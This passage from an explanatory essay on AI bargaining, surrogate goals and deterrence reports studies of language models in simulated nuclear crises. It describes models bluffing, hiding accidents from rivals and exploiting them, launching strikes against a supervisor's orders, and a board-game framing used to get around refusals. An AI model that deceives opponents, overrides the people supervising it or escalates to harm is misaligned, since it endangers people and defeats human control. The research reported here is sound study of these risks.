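|---|---|---|
| Send the army | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Yield | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also make a binding agreement that their commissions will use no armies and will choose only between sending their leader to claim the desert and yielding it. The agreement has to be binding because an armed country gets 5 against an unarmed one, which gets −5. The countries would also tell the commissions to treat two rival claims as being as bad as war, at −3 each. The commissions would then face the same numbers as in the table, so they should decide as they would have before. Where there would have been a war, two leaders would argue in the desert, and each country would actually get 1.

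If each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If each claims it half the time, the average rises from 0 to 1. Neither country has to know these odds or agree on who deserves the oil. Each country's instruction must apply only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise a country could profit by sending its army after all.

The argument assumes that players ignore options that are always worse, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. This is plausible for a program that acts on whatever payoffs its designers set, but less so for human commissioners, who might claim the desert more boldly if they knew that no one would die.

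Some conflicts have no harmless substitute for war. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) lets players also make payments to each other, destroy some of their own wealth, or sign insurance-like contracts with outsiders. In one example, two drivers head towards each other, and both get −9 if neither swerves. The players agree to write down their moves on paper first, then act on the result by a fixed rule that halves each player's original payoff and adds 2.5. The −9 becomes −2, and every other outcome is at least as good as before for both players. The structure of the game stays the same because the same rule applies to every outcome.

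If both write "dare", the rule still has them crash with a probability of 5 in 12. Otherwise both swerve and get 3 each, which brings each player's average to −2. A safe improvement can therefore make a disaster less likely without ruling it out. In tests on randomly generated games, payments between players made safe improvements much more common and larger. Enemies could make such payments only if they could enforce them, and they may not find an outsider whom both would trust with an insurance contract.

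*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) takes another approach, which it calls renegotiation. Programs first choose as they would have anyway, and if the result is bad for both, they replace it with a better one. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions simulated war as a version of this, in which AI systems that fail to reach a deal simulate a war and accept the outcome. If the simulation included soldiers and civilians in enough detail, and functionalists are right, it could itself create the suffering minds that a threatener might have created. A coarser simulation would avoid that, but the loser might dispute its result.

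### The April 2026 experiment

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They built 101 scenarios, each with a real threat and a surrogate threat to burn an equivalent amount of money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would cost him. If the surrogate goal worked, the model would give in to both threats equally often.

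They compared four methods.

- In simple prompting, the instructions explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- In the three-step method, the model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. In a separate conversation it translated the threat into the corresponding real one. In a third, it answered the real threat without seeing any mention of surrogate goals.
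- A variant of the three-step method used a model with extra training in the translation step.
- In fine-tuning, the researchers trained a model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to the real ones.

The models were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all well behind the best models of 2026. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, on 69 scenarios, and tested it on the other 32.

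Each model answered every scenario 20 times, which gave an estimate of how often it gave in. A method's score was the squared difference between the model's original rate of giving in to the real threat and its new rate of giving in to the surrogate threat, so the results are average errors, not success rates. Across the models, fine-tuning came closest to the target, followed closely by the three-step method, while simple prompting did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to real threats almost unchanged.

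The three-step method's result with GPT-3.5 is weaker than the ranking suggests, because the model often refused to translate threats and the method produced valid answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested for side effects in 1,216 situations without any threat, where the model could stop money from burning and a good method should leave its choices alone. The three-step method changed those choices by an average of about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Simple prompting changed them by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when it didn't, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9. Fine-tuning was best at producing the desired response, but the researchers favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

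The two better methods made little or no difference to scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. With simple prompting, Claude 3 Opus scored much lower, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores did not fall.

Initially, some models also tended never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers wrote instructions to make the models' responses more varied and to stop them giving in to pointless threats. The experiment therefore shows that developers can attach a surrogate goal to a model whose responses they have already shaped, but it provides less evidence about how a model would respond to threats without that preparation.

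### How threateners could adapt

The experiment's scenarios decided which threat the model faced, but a real threatener would choose, and a surrogate goal is useful only if the threatener chooses to target it. If both threats take the same resources and work equally well, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to yield to real threats. But if a threatener doesn't know about the surrogate goal or ignores it, that change makes the agent refuse more real threats, and threateners may carry some of them out.

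Threateners also know things that the agent does not. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the agent may therefore expect a threatener to target the surrogate when the threatener would rather target what the agent really cares about. Suppose the agent thinks either threat would cost its enemy 500 dollars to carry out, but the enemy can secretly do the real harm for 300. The enemy will then threaten the real harm. The agent could make the surrogate more tempting by giving in to surrogate threats more often, but it would then lose more to extortion.

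Threateners may also doubt that an agent really has the surrogate goal. Rivals learn what an agent values partly by watching what it works toward, and an agent with a good surrogate goal does nothing about it until somebody makes a threat. The agent could prove its concern by wasting some resources on the goal or by letting rivals inspect how it works, but rivals can't yet read the goals of a neural network.

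Surrogate goals are harder to use when several agents care about the same thing. Baumann considers a family whose members all want Alice to live. A threat to kill her puts pressure on all of them, but a threat to make the sphere that her surrogate goal is to prevent puts pressure only on her. Simulated minds raise the same problem, because hurting them would distress every agent that cares about them. A threatener that wanted concessions from twenty such agents would ignore a surrogate goal that only one of them held. All twenty would have to adopt the same surrogate goal, and each might prefer a rarer one that attracts fewer threats.

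If a failed negotiation no longer leads to a real war, each side may also demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that an agent should accept a safe improvement only if its rival's demands are the same as they would have been without it. For example, a rival that demands 60 per cent of a disputed resource would have to show that it would have demanded 60 per cent anyway. Proving this requires the kind of inspection that enemies are least willing to allow. Two rivals could also insist on different safe improvements and have to bargain over those.

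An agent that has already locked in a demand may be unable to adopt a surrogate goal later in a way its rivals would accept. A sensible safety rule could also stop an AI from adopting one. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal even if doing so would prevent further harm. The center still thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements by default, and it worries mainly about early commitments that rule them out.

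Some reprisals help the attacker apart from the fear they cause. Destroying a data centre weakens the enemy by removing its machines, and burning money does not, so a side at war would still want to hit the data centre. Hurting simulated minds has no such military use. A surrogate goal that redirects threats towards burning money therefore suits threats against simulated minds better than threats against hardware, unless the threatener wants the suffering for its own sake.

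The condition of exposure holds for AI systems acting for states about as well as it did in the war, if whoever decides on an attack considers what a reprisal would do to the people on their side. It is weaker for systems acting on their own goals. They can lose chips, money and secrets, but good copies or a short time horizon may make those losses too small to deter them. Threats against simulated minds don't solve this problem, because they give a system that is indifferent to those minds power over one that cares about them and can't reply in kind. Limiting such threats would require other punishments, probably by many agents acting together. Surrogate goals could make the threats less harmful when deterrence fails, but no one has tested them against a threatener that is free to choose its target.

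## How do language models behave when they can threaten one another?

In the surrogate-goal experiment, the researchers wrote every threat. Other studies have let language models threaten each other in simulated wars. These games offer some evidence on whether AI systems believe threats and hold back because of them. They also bear on the condition of reluctant organisations. German officers disliked gas long before anyone proposed using it, and a model might have picked up a similar dislike of some weapons from its training.

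In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented nations. Each simulated day the models chose actions ranging from private messages to cyberattacks and nuclear launches, and another model worked out the consequences. In a policy brief on the study, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reports that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and that some used nuclear weapons. The most escalatory model was the only one that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. That suggested ordinary safety training would make models more careful. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 test of twelve later models in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's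 orders.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London gave the models more opportunity to bluff. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play out crises between two fictional nuclear powers, one with far more warheads and the other with a far larger army. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

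Each turn, a model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose its action. The announcement could be a lie. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options described in words, to which Payne attached hidden numbers. Returning to pre-crisis positions counted as 0, all-out conventional war as 100, and an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration as 125. A limited nuclear strike on a military target counted as 450, a threat against major cities as 850, and an all-out nuclear attack as 1000. Eight options below 0 ranged from a symbolic concession to complete surrender.

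Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a side chose 125 or more, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would carry out an action one to three steps higher instead. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one aimed at military forces rather than cities. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level, including by accident.

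| Model | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Threat against cities, or worse (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting positions, which models did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of all choices.

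GPT-5.2 behaved differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, the median of its highest level was 175, and it lost all four games against other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, the median was 900, and it won six out of eight. On the last turn of a contest for mining rights, it used a nuclear weapon and won, after reasoning that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

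### Whether the threats worked

The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent. After the other 208 they stayed where they were or went further. Actual nuclear use was no more persuasive. By one of Payne's counts, opponents backed down after 18 per cent of tactical nuclear strikes, and by another after 4 out of 28. (The summary on the university's website, King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, gives 25 per cent, which in the paper is the figure for all nuclear-level actions, including mere announcements.)

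Payne concludes that threats more often provoke counter-escalation than compliance. His 73 per cent doesn't quite show that, because it combines opponents who escalated with opponents who changed nothing. A deterrent threat succeeds when the other side goes on as before. In 1942 Churchill threatened to answer gas with gas, and Germany continued not to use it. Payne's method would count that as a failure, since Germany did not de-escalate. He also gives no rate for turns on which nobody had made a threat, so it is hard to tell whether a 27 per cent de-escalation rate is low. The count does show that the models seldom retreated under threat, though making an enemy give up something it has already begun is usually harder than stopping it from starting.

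GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 threats, so the figure mostly reflects how two rivals and a copy of GPT-5.2 treated that model. It often threatened more than it then did, and its rivals noticed. Claude described it as a systematic bluffer. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 lost despite having the stronger nuclear force because its opponents expected it not to use that force. They thought w, the chance in the reprisal inequality that a victim chooses to reply, was low. When GPT-5.2 began to follow through in the deadline games, the share of its resolve ratings at "highly credible" rose from 43 to 67 per cent.

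The models keep track of who carries out threats, which deterrence requires, but they sometimes do so too slowly. In one game with a deadline, Gemini decided that GPT-5.2 was bluffing just before GPT-5.2 launched a series of nuclear strikes.

Finding a rival credible didn't always lead to restraint either. Two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible, but their game ended in seven turns, with one threatening the other's cities. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other highly credible, and they played all 40 turns without going further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Each pairing played only one game, but the results suggest that copies of a model restrain each other only if that model is inclined to hold back.

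Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, 46 times in all. The instructions suggested that a model consider telling its rival about an accident, but no model ever did. Gemini reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and decided to exploit that impression. Rivals mistook accidents for deliberate aggression. German officers who didn't want a gas war had accepted innocent explanations at Jaslo and Anzio, but the models didn't look for any, and the game gave them little reason to.

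### A game that rewarded escalation

Payne's scoring explains much of this. Each turn, the side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Until one side used a nuclear weapon, threatening cities earned no more territory than an ordinary nuclear threat, so first use also made later threats more valuable. Nuclear strikes destroyed forces on both sides, but civilian deaths did not affect the score.

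The gain from first use was therefore large, and the loss from a reprisal was small. In one scenario, both sides were also told that the enemy was about to launch, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. These instructions put p, the chance that the rival will strike anyway, close to 1 in the reprisal inequality. A careful commander who believed them might well have attacked too. The sides that refrained from using gas in the Second World War faced nearly the opposite payoffs, since gas promised little and both had cities to lose.

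*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post with a deliberately misleading headline, criticises the accidents in Payne's simulation because they could only make a choice more aggressive and Payne's totals include them. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one case and 725 in the other, and the program raised both to 1000, the level for all-out nuclear war, so its 14 per cent in the table is the result of accidents. Only Gemini chose an all-out attack. The post also objects to news coverage that reported nuclear use "95% of the time", because that figure was the share of games in which it occurred. No model used a nuclear weapon in more than about 11 per cent of its moves.

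The sample is also small. Each model played only 14 times, counting a game against its own copy as two. Claude used nuclear weapons in 12 of these and GPT-5.2 in 9. If the two were equally willing, chance would produce a gap at least that wide nearly two times in five. The change in GPT-5.2's behavior under a deadline is much harder to attribute to chance, because it used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. But the deadline games also had different stories, including the one about an imminent enemy launch, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

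### Asking for a decision without a score

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models without giving them a score. Experts in international relations wrote 151 situations, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about acquiring nuclear weapons, preventing others from acquiring them, and agreeing to limit them. The researchers varied which country made the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation questions, a model recommended either no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

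Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. GPT-5.2, which had used nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's deadline games, almost never recommended using them here.

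These models treat a threat as quite different from an attack, roughly as the wartime governments did with gas. But the benchmark uses single questions in which no opponent threatens the model and nothing happens after it answers. It therefore measures a habit and can't show how a model would respond to a threat of reprisal.

The models' answers to the same prompt also varied between runs. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. If a model picks a nuclear option one time in five, asking it five times will produce at least one such answer in about 67 per cent of cases, so a staff officer who wanted that recommendation could ask again. This matters even if models never control weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes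 Payne as saying that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", though he expects models to increasingly influence human strategists.

The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The pledge was evidently in the models' training data, and they at least sometimes applied it unprompted. For three of the eight models, the share of nuclear answers rose by 4 to 8 percentage points when added sentences described a threat to national survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike.

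Jensen and colleagues had no human experts answer the same questions, so nobody can tell whether a general would have made more or fewer nuclear threats than the models. They cite an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

### When a clash would hurt both sides

Another benchmark, *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compares situations in which hostility benefits a player with situations in which it is disastrous. GPT-5.1 turned entries in a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 stories, each built on a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development while a rival makes the same choice. Fifteen models played against copies of themselves and, on average, reached the outcome with the highest combined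 payoff 61 per cent of the time.

The figure was 47 per cent in stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and 77 per cent in those based on Chicken, in which two drivers must each decide whether to swerve. The models held back more often when a clash would be the worst outcome for them too, the kind of caution that deterrence by punishment relies on. The comparison slightly favours Chicken, because an outcome in which only one driver swerves often scores as well as one in which both do.

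Models differ enormously, which averages don't show. In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the cooperative result 98 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 59 per cent, and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. Two enemies could easily end up with agents from opposite ends of that range. When Cobben and colleagues had different models play each other, scores fell by 6 points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

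The models' restraint also depended on the story. Adding numerical payoffs to it cut the rate of good outcomes by about 11 points. When the researchers removed the story and gave only the numbers of a Prisoner's Dilemma, models defected about 91 per cent of the time. A government that gave its agent a table of payoffs might therefore get a much harsher agent than a government that described the people who would die.

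Promises could make matters worse. In Chicken, many models drove straight on when told that the other had promised to swerve. Crashes rose from 6 per cent of games to 26 per cent when the players exchanged messages, and to 38 per cent when the prompt described binding contracts. An unconditional promise gave the other player a reason to attack, as it does between programs that can read each other's code. A trusted mediator who privately advised both players helped most, raising the average score by 31 points, but rival states at war seldom have one.

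### Holding back with nothing to fear

None of this shows whether restraint comes from fear of retaliation or dislike of the weapon, a difficulty historians of gas warfare also face. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) separates the two by giving one side a nuclear monopoly. A model advises a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha can launch a nuclear strike, destroy its rival and win at no risk. The prompt tells the model to win and doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Alpha is losing in one version, level with its rival in another, and sure to win without launching in the third.

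Touchent ran each case 30 times. These are the launch rates in English for five of the nine models:

| Model | Losing | Level | Winning anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fear of a reprisal can't explain why Opus held back when the sides were level, because no reprisal was possible. Opus had learned some reluctance to use the weapon, but it mostly disappeared when launching was the only way to win. GPT-5.2 showed no reluctance, even though launching gained it nothing in the third case.

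Language also affected how often Sonnet launched. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. In a separate test where Alpha was already winning, Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language Sonnet was told to reason in. It launched 93 per cent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 per cent in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned the moral cost of a launch, which was not in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the bomb carries different associations. If so, a model's reluctance comes from what people have written, just as the norm against gas spread partly through what people wrote after 1918. However, five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

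Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Refusing is probably the clearest sign of reluctance a model can give, and the board game framing removed it. The launch rates therefore measure how often models launch once someone has got around their refusals. They are still relevant, because a government that wanted an answer would also try to get around a refusal.

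### Models without anything to lose

The newer studies show more clearly than those from 2024 what changes a model's behaviour. GPT-5.2 took all of the 2026 tests described here. It launched every time in Touchent's English version and almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen's, while in Payne's game its behaviour depended on whether there was a deadline. Payne thinks training from human feedback raised its threshold for escalation without forbidding it, which fits these results, but outsiders can't check it. Developers have since replaced the models Payne used, and Touchent's results for later Claude models differ so much from one another that a successor's behaviour is hard to predict.

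All these models were also playing a role. GPT-5.2 loses nothing if its fictional country loses its cities, so its own L in the reprisal inequality is zero, and how much it weighs the loss depends only on its instructions, which were usually to win. An agent that could lose its own chips, or months of progress towards its goal, might be more careful than a model in a wargame, but it might also strike earlier to protect them. A fairer test would give two agents real work, let each destroy some of the other's, make such attacks unprofitable if the victim retaliated, and measure how long they left each other alone.

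These experiments therefore settle little about fear of reprisal. They are better evidence on the condition that organisations are reluctant to use the weapon, which holds only weakly for AI models. Some models have learned to avoid a weapon they could use without punishment, but an owner chooses which model to use, writes its instructions and can train it further. The armed services of 1940 were harder to replace, and their officers could argue with their leaders or quietly fail to pass on an order. The models' reluctance was also weakest when they were about to lose, whereas the German high command grew more careful with gas as defeat approached.
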